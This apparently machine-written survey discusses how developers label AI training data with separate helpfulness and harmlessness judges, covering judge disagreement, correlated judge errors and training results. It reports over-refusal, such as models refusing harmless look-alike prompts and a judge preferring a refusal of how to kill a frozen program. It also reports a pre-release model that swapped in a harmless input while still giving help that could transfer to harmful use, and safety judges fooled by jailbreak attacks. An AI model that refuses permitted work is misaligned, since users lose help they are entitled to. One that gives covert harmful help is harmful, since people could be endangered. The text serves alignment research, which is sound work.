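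Progress on the hardest prompts has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often models avoided disallowed content on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. From GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 80.8% to 98.2% for hate but fell from 95.5% to 93.4% for violent illicit behaviour and from 80.0% to 70.8% for gore. These figures reflect the whole training process, so we can't tell from them whether the safe-completion reward caused any of the changes.

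OpenAI has meanwhile brought back firmer refusals for some users and subjects. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company also adjusted its next models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

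Redirecting a harmful request to a safe alternative can still help with the original goal. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model, with its biology classifiers switched off, sometimes substituted a harmless input but kept giving help that could transfer to harmful use. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test. A safe alternative deserves credit only if it doesn't also serve the original purpose. A helpfulness judge that ignores harm can't check this, so the harmlessness judge has to compare the substitute with the original request as well as look for forbidden content.

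## What should be done when the two judges disagree?

A developer should first find out why the judges disagree, because the right label depends on the cause. The two goals may really conflict, one judge may have made a mistake, or the content policy may not settle the case. Many pipelines skip this step and apply one rule to every conflicting pair, such as dropping the pair or following the harmlessness judge. Either rule can hide a judge's mistakes. Adding another AI judge catches fewer of these mistakes than it seems to, because AI judges tend to make the same ones.

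### How often do the judges disagree?

How often the two judges disagree depends heavily on the prompts. BeaverTails is a dataset of answers to safety-related questions, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the two labels favoured different responses in 53.83% of its pairs. In HelpSteer, which rates responses on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the conflict rate was 11.86% for three qualities and 17.94% for five.

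Reward models can disagree even more. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scored a model's responses with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way only 26.0% of the time on Anthropic's data and 26.1% on BeaverTails, whereas random rankings would agree half the time. Some of these conflicts probably mean little, because a reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score and so ranks one above the other even when both are equally safe. A harmlessness model trained on Anthropic's data also tends to favour refusals.

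Conflicts seem much rarer in medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between two answers and rated both for safety. They rated their chosen answer as less safe in 4.0% of 5,162 votes, and as no safer in 46.0%. They chose the answer they preferred overall, so they may already have taken safety into account.

### Three causes of a conflicting pair

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages. One response explains how to install spyware, and the other declines and suggests talking to the partner. A helpfulness judge that ignores harm prefers the spyware guide, and the harmlessness judge prefers the refusal. Each is right by its own criterion, so the developer has to decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more.

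Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program. One response gives the command, and the other refuses to discuss killing. If the harmlessness judge reacts to the word "kill" and prefers the refusal, the disagreement comes from that judge's mistake, not from a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness judges make mistakes too, for instance by preferring a long, confident answer with the wrong drug dose to a short, correct one.

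In other cases, the content policy doesn't settle which response is acceptable. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a parent who wants a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The model wrote one, and two other models judged it against OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. The rules don't specify whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

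Judge errors can account for a large share of conflicts even when the judge is usually right. Suppose 1,000 pairs of responses include 50 real conflicts, and in the other 950 the more helpful response is also the safer one. If the harmlessness judge gets 5% of those 950 wrong and neither judge makes any other errors, there will be about 48 false conflicts, nearly half of the 98 total.

### Telling the causes apart

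Three checks help to identify the cause:

| Check | Real conflict | Error by one judge | Unsettled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the judgment | Verdicts stay the same | A random error often disappears, but a systematic one stays | Verdict may change |
| Ask a second judge of the same kind | Agrees with the first | Disagrees, unless it makes the same error | Often disagrees |
| Compare with the written policy | Supports the harmlessness verdict | Contradicts the harmlessness verdict, if that is the mistake | Gives no answer, or two |

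When repeating a judgment, the developer should also swap the order of the responses. Lyu and Rahmani cite Norman and colleagues' finding that two judges in commercial use gave very consistent verdicts on repeated runs but were strongly biased by the order of the responses, so rerunning them with the same order would not have exposed the bias.

Rewording the policy is another useful test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges records of AI agents' behaviour and a safety policy, then rewrote the policy without changing its content. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes expected from rerunning the judge. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on unambiguous cases, so a verdict that depends on the wording doesn't prove that the policy is unclear.

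A second judge can check the first only if both answer the same question. A helpfulness judge can disagree with a harmlessness judge without either being wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's rules and had them assess 5,000 responses. Any two agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of responses as problematic or ambiguous, compared with about 36% for each of the others.

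Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements they examined came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. They had designed the prompts to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests. But conflicting pairs involve similar choices, so disagreement between two harmlessness judges may be due more to ambiguity in the policy than to a mistake by either judge.

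A developer can check a verdict against the policy by having the harmlessness judge name the rule that the losing response breaks. In the frozen-program example, the losing response breaks no rule. In other cases, two rules conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions often conflicted with its safety restrictions when a risky question could have come from a genuine researcher. When rules conflict, the developer has to clarify the policy and judge similar pairs again.

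A helpfulness error usually needs a different check, because a content policy rarely helps determine which of two safe answers is more accurate or complete. A second helpfulness judge or someone who knows the subject can check that.

### How reliable are harmlessness judges?

Some apparent mistakes are differences in policy. Qwen compared safety classifiers on public benchmarks and found that their standards differed. For example, WildGuard's verdicts closely matched the labels in the Aegis dataset, but WildGuard was too strict for OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The two evaluators that gave different safety rates for the Qwen3-4B models may also have applied different standards.

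Qwen created its "controversial" label to identify these borderline cases. The team split its training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe ones, which made one stricter than the other. Both classifiers then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked an example as controversial when their predictions conflicted.

A developer can count controversial examples as unsafe or safe, depending on the policy. The table shows how this choice affected the 4-billion-parameter classifier's F1 scores for labelling prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the classifier caught with the share of its warnings that were correct.

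| Benchmark | No controversial label | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

The choice mattered less when the classifier labelled responses, as a harmlessness judge does. On five of seven response benchmarks, the choice changed the score by about two points or less. The "controversial" label is still useful for sorting conflicting pairs, since it suggests that someone should check the policy before deciding which response wins.

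Judges make more serious errors when someone is trying to provoke harmful output. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the average accuracy of four safety judges was only slightly better than chance. For responses from Llama 3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

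These judges would probably do better on ordinary preference data. The researchers collected labels only for responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (about 22%) harmful. They also counted an attempt to help with a harmful request as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, and the judges may not have used the same standard. But the result is a warning for developers who use red-teaming prompts to build preference data, because many of their conflicting pairs will come from attacks like these.

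### An audit of safety preference labels

Lyu and Rahmani's method stores the facts behind each label, so a reviewer can trace a disputed label to a particular fact or rule. Their October 2026 audit examined how reliably Llama 3.3 70B recorded those facts.

The researchers compared the facts the model recorded about 200 prompts with the most common answers from six people. Among prompts with usable output and no tie between the people, the model matched the most common answer 78.6% of the time on the topic, 93.7% on whether the user wanted a specific method, and 76.4% on whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. In all 43 errors on the last question, the model recorded a request for steps where people saw none. Under the rules, this error can cause a useful answer on a sensitive topic to be labeled "harmful compliance".

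For eight of the 200 prompts, the model refused or wrote a supportive message instead of giving the facts. All eight were among the 22 prompts with harmful requests about self-harm. A pipeline that silently drops failed outputs would therefore lose examples on one of the subjects where good labels matter most.

The model's reading of a prompt also depended on the response that came with it. In an earlier version of the method, the model recorded facts about the prompt and the response together, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently for the two responses. Having the model read each prompt once, without a response, reversed 65 of the 465 labels used for training. Having two other language models record the facts about the prompts reversed 46 and 40 of the labels.

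Lyu and Rahmani also used the same Llama model as a direct judge, which placed each response in one of their five classes without recording any facts. This judge picked a winner in 443 pairs and reversed the rule-based label in 93 of them (21%). A model trained on the direct judge's labels refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on the rule-based labels. The two models showed no detectable difference in refusals of harmful prompts.

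The researchers used the rule-based method to select the pairs, which may have favoured that method, and they didn't establish which labels were correct. But the experiment shows that changing about a fifth of the labels can affect how often a model over-refuses. It also illustrates why it helps to record the reasons for a verdict, because a developer can then correct one misread fact instead of guessing why the judge preferred a refusal.

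### Why two judges can make the same mistake

A developer might use one base model for both judges, with a different prompt or different fine-tuning for each. Both judges then start with the same knowledge and gaps. If the base model has learned the wrong maximum dose for a painkiller, the helpfulness judge may rate a response with that dose as accurate, and the harmlessness judge may rate it as safe. Because the judges agree, a review of their disagreements would miss the error.

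The probability that both judges miss a bad response depends on how strongly their errors correlate:

P(both fooled) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of bad responses that each judge misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose p is 10%. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both judges miss 1% of bad responses. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. The second judge then catches 45% of the bad responses that the first one misses, compared with 90% when the errors are independent.

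Measured correlations are a little below 0.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39 on those questions and 0.44 on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. At a correlation of 0.44, about 5% of the bad responses in the example above would fool both judges.

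Kohli used the correlation to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and two judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 1.4. On the sentence questions, the panel was wrong in 9.1% of the cases where all nine judges agreed, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

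Choosing judges from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. The average error correlation was higher for pairs from the same company than for pairs from different companies, by about 0.05 on the sentence questions and about 0.11 on RewardBench. The most correlated pair on the sentence questions was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

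Newer and more specialised judges share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three low-priced language models with two "decision models", classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If the errors were independent, 50.3% would be expected to match. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

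A developer can use a decision model first and send uncertain cases to a language model, in the hope of saving money and improving accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. Some of the errors the judges shared may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters, since most of the judges graded more harshly than people did.

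Schwinn and colleagues found similar overlap among safety judges. Three of their four judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. For some kinds of harmful request, the judges were almost unanimous but usually wrong.

Shared errors can also favour the model being trained. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a judge often marked a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, in some cases especially models from the judge's own company.

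None of these studies measured the correlation between a helpfulness judge and a harmlessness judge. It may be lower than 0.4 because the two judges answer different questions, but it is unlikely to be zero if both rely on the same false belief. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement within a panel cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. Developers therefore need people to check the pairs on which the judges disagree and a random sample of the pairs on which they agree.

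### Dropping the pair

Some developers remove pairs on which the judges disagree, because these pairs give the model contradictory training signals. *VC-Soup* (2026) puts the scores from several reward models on a common scale, measures how consistently the models favour the same response in each pair, and uses this measure to filter the data.

If a developer drops every pair on which the judges disagree, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels will be identical on the remaining pairs, so either judge could have labelled them alone. The model also loses many of the examples that teach it to decline harmful requests. For example, a helpfulness judge that ignores harm will prefer a competent spyware guide to any refusal, so the developer will drop every pair that contrasts the two.

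Strict filtering can also leave very little data. *STAGE* (2026) tried to keep only pairs in which the winner was at least as good as the loser on all 15 qualities. This left fewer than 2,000 training examples from 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a different filter, keeping only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2% of the winners in their PKU-SafeRLHF data unsafe, because a winner there only had to be the safer of the two responses. In the part of Anthropic's data they used, it rated 87.2% of the losers safe. At most 17.8% of the first dataset and 12.8% of the second could therefore pass the filter. The researchers trained all their models on the filtered data, so their results don't show whether filtering helped.

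Meta's work on Llama 2 is an early example of excluding one kind of conflict. Its annotators chose the better of two responses and, for the safety data, also recorded which responses were safe. The safety pairs fell into three groups:

| Preferred response | Other response | Share of safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

Meta left out every pair in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response. The three shares add up to 100%, so they don't show how many pairs Meta excluded. If it excluded 1%, most were probably annotator mistakes, but if it excluded 15%, its belief was doubtful.

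The excluded pairs could have contained useful information. An annotator might have preferred a good answer to a curt refusal, but marked the answer unsafe because the guidelines were too strict. Enough such pairs on one subject would have been evidence that Meta's guidelines encouraged over-refusal. Other excluded pairs might have revealed careless labels, or risks that annotators thought worth taking. A developer who drops such pairs from training should still keep them, count them by subject and have someone review a sample.

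### Letting harmlessness decide

A rule like DPO-safe-first, from *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, marks the refusal as the preferred response in the spyware example. The model then learns to prefer the refusal, a lesson it would miss if the pair were dropped.

This rule also turns every false alarm into a training label. In the example with 1,000 pairs, letting the harmlessness judge decide all 98 conflicts would mean choosing the wrong winner in about 48 pairs. Many of those errors would probably favour refusals, because harmlessness judges rarely flag them. DPO-safe-first limits the damage by ignoring small differences in harmlessness between two safe responses, but it can't correct the error when the judge marks a safe response as unsafe.

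Following the harmlessness judge makes most sense when the policy clearly forbids one response and a second harmlessness judge agrees. If the judge calls a response "controversial" or cannot name a rule the response breaks, the developer has less reason to trust the harmlessness label.

### Keeping both labels

A developer who trains two reward models can keep every pair and label it separately for each model. The rule for combining the two models' scores resolves the conflict later. Judge errors remain in the data, but wrongly flagging a response as harmful affects only the harmlessness model.

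Keeping both labels is harder with DPO, which trains the language model directly. One approach is to calculate a DPO loss for each label and add them using weights:

loss = −w × log σ(z) − (1 − w) × log σ(−z)

When the judges disagree about a pair, the helpfulness term in the loss pushes up z, the more helpful response's DPO reward margin over the other, and the harmlessness term pushes it down. The loss is lowest when σ(z) = w, where w is the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, training therefore pulls the margin towards zero, and the model learns to favour neither response. With 70% of the weight on helpfulness, the loss is lowest at a margin of only 0.85.

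Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflicts by building training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They trained models on these sets with two other DPO methods. One trains a separate model for each quality and averages their parameters, and the other adjusts the DPO loss using a reward model for one quality. With both methods, more conflicts made the models less helpful and less harmless. At 90%, averaging produced models barely better than the starting model.

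Removing conflicting pairs also had a drawback, because changing the weights then had less effect on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Conflicting pairs seem to teach a model how the two qualities differ, which it needs to learn for a developer to be able to adjust the balance.

Li and colleagues therefore replaced the conflict with a better response. Their method starts with one model trained for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and has four steps:

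1. Combine the two models with different weights to generate new responses.
2. Have the models review each response for flaws and revise it.
3. Keep a revised response only if it scores higher than both originals on both qualities.
4. Train on pairs in which the new response beats each original.

On BeaverTails, this method raised average reward scores by 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness over the baselines. The trained models also did the scoring in step 3, so a mistake they share could let a bad response through. The method needs a response that is better on both qualities. If the helpfulness score measures only how well a response follows the request, no safe response to a request for spyware can score higher on helpfulness than a working guide.

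### Sending the pair to a person

Human review is the most expensive option. If half of 100,000 pairs conflict and each human comparison costs at least a dollar, reviewing them all costs at least $50,000. The automated checks can reduce that cost by handling the clear cases, so that people review only the pairs that two harmlessness judges disagree on or that the policy doesn't settle.

People also disagree about harm. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers disagreed on about a third of safety rankings. But people's mistakes may overlap less than those of AI judges. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, while the nine AI judges were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5. The human estimate may be too high because it assumes that annotators are interchangeable.

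Reviewers should record why the judges disagreed as well as which response they preferred. If the harmlessness judge made a mistake, the developer can look for the same mistake in other pairs. If the policy was unclear, a new rule or example can settle many similar pairs. If the conflict is real, the reviewer's choice shows how much risk they would accept for a useful answer, and the developer can compare that with the weight or limit in the combination rule.

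## Do models trained on separately judged data turn out better?

In the two closest comparisons, models trained on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did better than models trained on one overall label. The gain in one comparison averaged about four points of win rate. Both comparisons used human labels, but they also changed the training algorithm along with the labels, so the labels may explain only part of the gain. In two 2026 experiments with automated judges, training on one quality alone hurt the other, but neither experiment included a judge that rated both qualities together.

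### Single and separate labels on the same responses

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected a single overall label and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pairs of responses. In one of their examples, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons. One response starts to help and the other refuses. The single label marks the refusal as better overall, while the separate labels mark the first response as more helpful and the refusal as safer.

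Twenty-eight annotators labelled the data, with GPT-4 suggesting answers. They first marked each response as safe or unsafe, and they could see those marks when they compared two responses. The single overall preference labels were therefore better informed than most labels of that kind, which should have narrowed any gap between the two methods.

The researchers then trained three small chat models, each built on a different generation of Meta's Llama. Each model had one version trained on single labels and another trained on separate labels. The table shows how often each version's responses beat the starting model's:

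| Starting model | Helpfulness, single labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on separate labels had the higher win rate in all six comparisons, although the lead for Alpaca1 on harmlessness was only 0.4 points. Alpaca2 and Alpaca3 improved clearly on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the separate labels did not simply trade one for the other.

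These win rates are all against a weak starting model, which may make the two versions look more alike than they are. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the separate-label version of Alpaca3 would beat the single-label version about 60% of the time on helpfulness and 65% on harmlessness. The real figures could be higher, since the same calculation predicts a 67% win rate on helpfulness for another pair of Alpaca1 models, but Ji and colleagues measured 81%.

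BeaverTails, an earlier dataset than PKU-SafeRLHF, also has separate labels. Models trained on it beat their starting models only 75% to 79% of the time on helpfulness and 64% to 84% on harmlessness. They did worse than the single-label PKU-SafeRLHF models in every case, despite the separate labels and a more elaborate training algorithm. PKU-SafeRLHF has more varied prompts and fewer garbled responses, and its responses come from all three of the models in the test. A developer with a limited budget might gain more from improving the prompts and responses than from paying for a second label.

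### Single labels in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues ran a similar test with the responses from their first round of Safe RLHF. They collected one overall preference for each pair of responses and trained a model on these preferences in the conventional way. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

One reason may be that annotators giving an overall label have to pick a winner even when both responses are unsafe. Both were unsafe in 44% of the 31,335 pairs from that round, and only 15% had one safe and one unsafe response. If both responses explain how to rob a house, annotators may prefer the clearer explanation, and training will then push the model towards it. With separate labels, annotators mark both responses unsafe, so the cost model learns to penalise both.

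The annotators' priorities may also explain the result. Every overall label includes some trade-off between helpfulness and harm that the developer doesn't know. If the annotators gave harm little weight, a model trained on their labels would become more helpful and only slightly safer, as this one did. Dai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained on separate labels but gave harm a low fixed weight. The single labels could therefore have accurately recorded the annotators' preferences and still produced a model that was less safe than the researchers wanted.

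### What changed along with the labels

In both studies, the single-label models learned from one reward model using ordinary PPO, while the separate-label models used a version of PPO that limits harm and adjusts the weight on it during training. Dai and colleagues got quite different models from the same separate labels by changing only how training weighted the two scores. Some or all of the gain could therefore have come from a better algorithm rather than the separate labels.

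The separate-label models were also trained on more information about each pair. They learned from two comparisons and a safe-or-unsafe mark on each response, while the single-label models learned from one comparison. The marks may have helped more than the second comparison. A developer could use them with single labels too, for example by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of any response that a safety classifier flags, but neither study tested this.

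The choice of test may also have favoured separate labels. Ji and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the same two qualities that annotators judged for the separate labels. The single-label models were trained on judgments of which response was better overall, which an overall win rate would have measured.

Ji and colleagues used one random seed. Rerunning reinforcement learning with a different seed can produce a noticeably different model, so a gap of three to six points in a single run is only moderately strong evidence, though the agreement across three starting models strengthens it.

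### Choosing pairs with two automated judges

Huang, Lin and colleagues tested automated judges in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026). They took harmful prompts from one dataset and ordinary prompts from another, then had a Llama 3 chat model write 16, 32 or 64 responses to each. Llama Guard labelled every response safe or unsafe, and a reward model scored its quality.

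Under the researchers' threshold rule, the winner was the safe response with the highest quality score, and the loser was the unsafe response with the lowest. If every response was safe, the loser was the one with the lowest quality score.

The researchers trained models on these pairs with DPO. They also trained models on safety pairs alone and on helpfulness pairs alone. The table's results for pairs chosen with both judges are from 16 responses per prompt. The helpfulness win rate compares each model with the starting model, so 50% means no change.

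| Training data | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Safety pairs alone | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness pairs alone | 30.00% | 68.32% |
| Both judges, all pairs together | 99.52% | 54.41% |
| Both judges, one goal after the other | 99.81% | 39.56% |

Training on either quality alone made the model worse at the other. Using both judges and training on all the pairs together avoided this. The resulting model gave almost no harmful responses and showed a small gain in helpfulness, but it was still about 14 points less helpful than the model trained on helpfulness alone.

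The last two rows show how much the training schedule can matter. Both models used the same rule for choosing pairs, but the one trained on the two goals in turn was 15 points less helpful than the other, and less helpful than the starting model. If a study changed both the labels and the schedule, researchers could easily attribute the result to the wrong change.

The harmlessness results probably overstate how safe the two-judge models are. Llama Guard both chose their training pairs and scored the test, so any harmful response that it tends to miss would have gone undetected in both steps. The test prompts were all harmful requests, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Excessive caution would show up only in the helpfulness win rate, which came from ordinary prompts.

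A joint judge would also have rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, and might have chosen many of the same pairs. The experiment is good evidence that a developer should judge both qualities, but it can't show whether to use one verdict or two.

### Do the prompts limit both scores?

Huang and colleagues were more interested in why helpfulness stalled at about 54%. They argue that most prompts let a model do well on only one quality. A harmful request is easy to answer safely but hard to answer helpfully as well, while an ordinary request is easy to answer helpfully but offers little practice in avoiding harm. If so, sampling more responses won't help, because none of them can score high on both.

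Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64 hardly changed the spread of helpfulness scores, and over 30% of the responses to harmful prompts still got the lowest score. The models trained on the larger samples were no more helpful, with win rates between 53% and 54% at every sample size.

The first observation is weak evidence. All the responses come from the same model, so the share with each score should stay about the same however many it generates, just as rolling a die 64 times instead of 16 doesn't make sixes more common. Generating more responses should improve the best one in each sample, which becomes the winner. The second observation is more relevant, since better winners did not produce a better model. But this could also happen if the reward model doesn't reliably score excellent responses above good ones, or if DPO gains little from the difference.

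The ceiling also depends on how the judge defines helpfulness. Huang and colleagues told their helpfulness judge to ignore whether a response was illegal or dangerous, so even a considerate refusal scored badly. A judge that gives credit for good refusals, like the one OpenAI used for safe-completions, would raise the ceiling on the same harmful prompts.

Huang and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts, using a method they call MORA:

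1. Find harmful prompts on which the model's responses score below 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness on average.
2. Combine each one with a random ordinary request. A language model writes four versions that sound like a real user asking for both things.
3. Have the model being trained write eight responses to each version, then score them for safety and quality.
4. Discard any version whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, keep the version with the largest quality gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one.
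5. Train on that pair with DPO.

For example, a user might ask for help with the layout of a CV and then ask in passing how to get into a former boss's email account. The best response helps with the CV and declines the other request. It can score well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas refusing both requests is safe but unhelpful, and complying with both is unsafe.

The researchers replaced their ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these prompts. In a test with a different set of helpfulness data, the resulting model gave harmless responses 96.54% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%. Of the six other methods they tried, the one with the best average scored 94.03% and 70.06%. The change in helpfulness data accounts for some of the difference between this 79% win rate and the earlier 54%.

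A second test kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added up to 5,000 combined prompts. As the researchers added more, harmlessness stayed above 97% and the helpfulness win rate rose to about 73%. The total amount of data grew too, so part of this gain could come from having more examples of any kind.

The method does not directly discourage over-refusal. The losing response must be unsafe, so a flat refusal never loses. The training data includes good partial answers that win, but none that beat a refusal.

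MORA does show a practical use for separate scores. In its first step, the developer needs to find prompts that get safe but unhelpful responses. With only an overall score, they can't distinguish these from prompts that get helpful but slightly unsafe responses.

### Training agents on safety, helpfulness or the average

Plaut trained agents that use tools, and scored their safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3 with the edited ToolEmu prompts. The training data came from 27 language models, each of which attempted all 144 tasks. Plaut built three kinds of preference data from these attempts. The preferred attempt had the higher safety score in the first kind, the higher helpfulness score in the second, and the higher average of the two in the third.

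Plaut then used DPO to train four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two AI evaluators supplied the scores, and whichever one had scored a model's training data, the other scored its test results. This guards against a model learning the quirks of one evaluator. The table averages the published results across the four models and both evaluators, for the setting that let training change the models most:

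| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Average of both | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |

Agents trained on the average were a little more helpful and a little less safe than agents trained for safety, and their average score was no higher. Across all the trained models, gains in safety came with proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77).

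Safety training also lasted better than helpfulness training. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain remained after later training on helpfulness, compared with training on helpfulness alone. With the averages in the table, this is:

(2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 0.84

About 84% of the gain remained, but later safety training erased almost all of the effect of helpfulness training. However, helpfulness training had hardly raised helpfulness, perhaps because the starting models already acted at the first opportunity. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

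GPT-5.1, one of the models that supplied the training data, used better strategies and averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety. Looking up the missing information before acting is often enough. Plaut suggests that the models trained on the average may have had too little data to learn this. They had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the evaluator, while the other datasets had more than 10,000 each.

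The rule for selecting pairs probably made this worse. Plaut kept a pair only if the two attempts differed by at least 2 points on the score being used. When that score was the average, the sum of the two scores had to differ by at least 4 points. Neither score can differ by more than 3, so the winner had to be better on both.

Suppose one agent checks a patient's records before changing a dose and scores 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. A second guesses the dose and scores 0 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and a third refuses and scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. The first agent averages 3 and the other two average 1.5. That gap of 1.5 points is below the cut-off, so the model never learns directly that checking the records is better than guessing or refusing. Most of its examples contrast agents that did well on both qualities with agents that did badly on both. A cut-off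 of 1 point would have kept both missing comparisons.

The disappointing result is therefore weak evidence against combining separate scores. It is not evidence about joint scoring, because the average combined scores from two separate prompts. It does show that a filter can remove the most useful pairs even when the scores are right.

### The case for joint scoring

Whether a response is harmful can depend on how much it helps. One ToolEmu task is to send firefighters to a burning building, and Plaut points out that refusing could be one of the least safe responses. Yet under ToolEmu's safety prompt, the score depends on the risks of the actions an agent takes, and an agent that takes no risky action gets the top score of 3. Read literally, that rule gives a 3 to an agent that lets the building burn. A joint judge would be unlikely to make that mistake if asked which agent handled the emergency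 better.

A developer could fix this by telling the safety judge to count the harm from failing to act. But then the safety judge has to assess how well the agent did its job, which is most of what the helpfulness judge does. The two scores would overlap more, so the developer would gain less by asking for both.

A joint judge can also weigh helpfulness against harmlessness differently for each prompt. A small risk may be worth taking to answer a nurse's question about a maximum dose, but not to make a prank funnier. With a fixed weight, a given loss of harmlessness counts the same in both cases. Wen and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o choose a weight for each question, but choosing that weight is a joint judgement about how much each quality matters.

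Joint scoring is also simpler, because the developer doesn't have to put two scores on the same scale, choose a combination rule or decide what to do with conflicting pairs. But changing the trade-off means running the judge again, which is a bigger drawback for a company that expects to revise its policy than for a researcher who needs one dataset.

Judging helpfulness and harmlessness together saves only a modest amount on judging, because separate prompts increase the number of requests much more than the cost. It saves more during reinforcement learning, where a developer with two reward models has to keep both in memory and run both on every response.

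Some results suggest joint labels are good enough for many purposes. In Ji and colleagues' test, models trained on joint labels still beat their starting models more than 80% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some developers mix the approaches. The harmlessness judge for LLM-jp-4, released in 2026, gives a safe but useless response a lower score than a safe and useful one.

The closest test with an AI judge had the opposite result. Labels from Lyu and Rahmani's direct judge, which gave a joint verdict, led to more over-refusal than their rule-based labels. But the rule-based labels were based on a list of facts about the prompt, not on separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

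### A clean test

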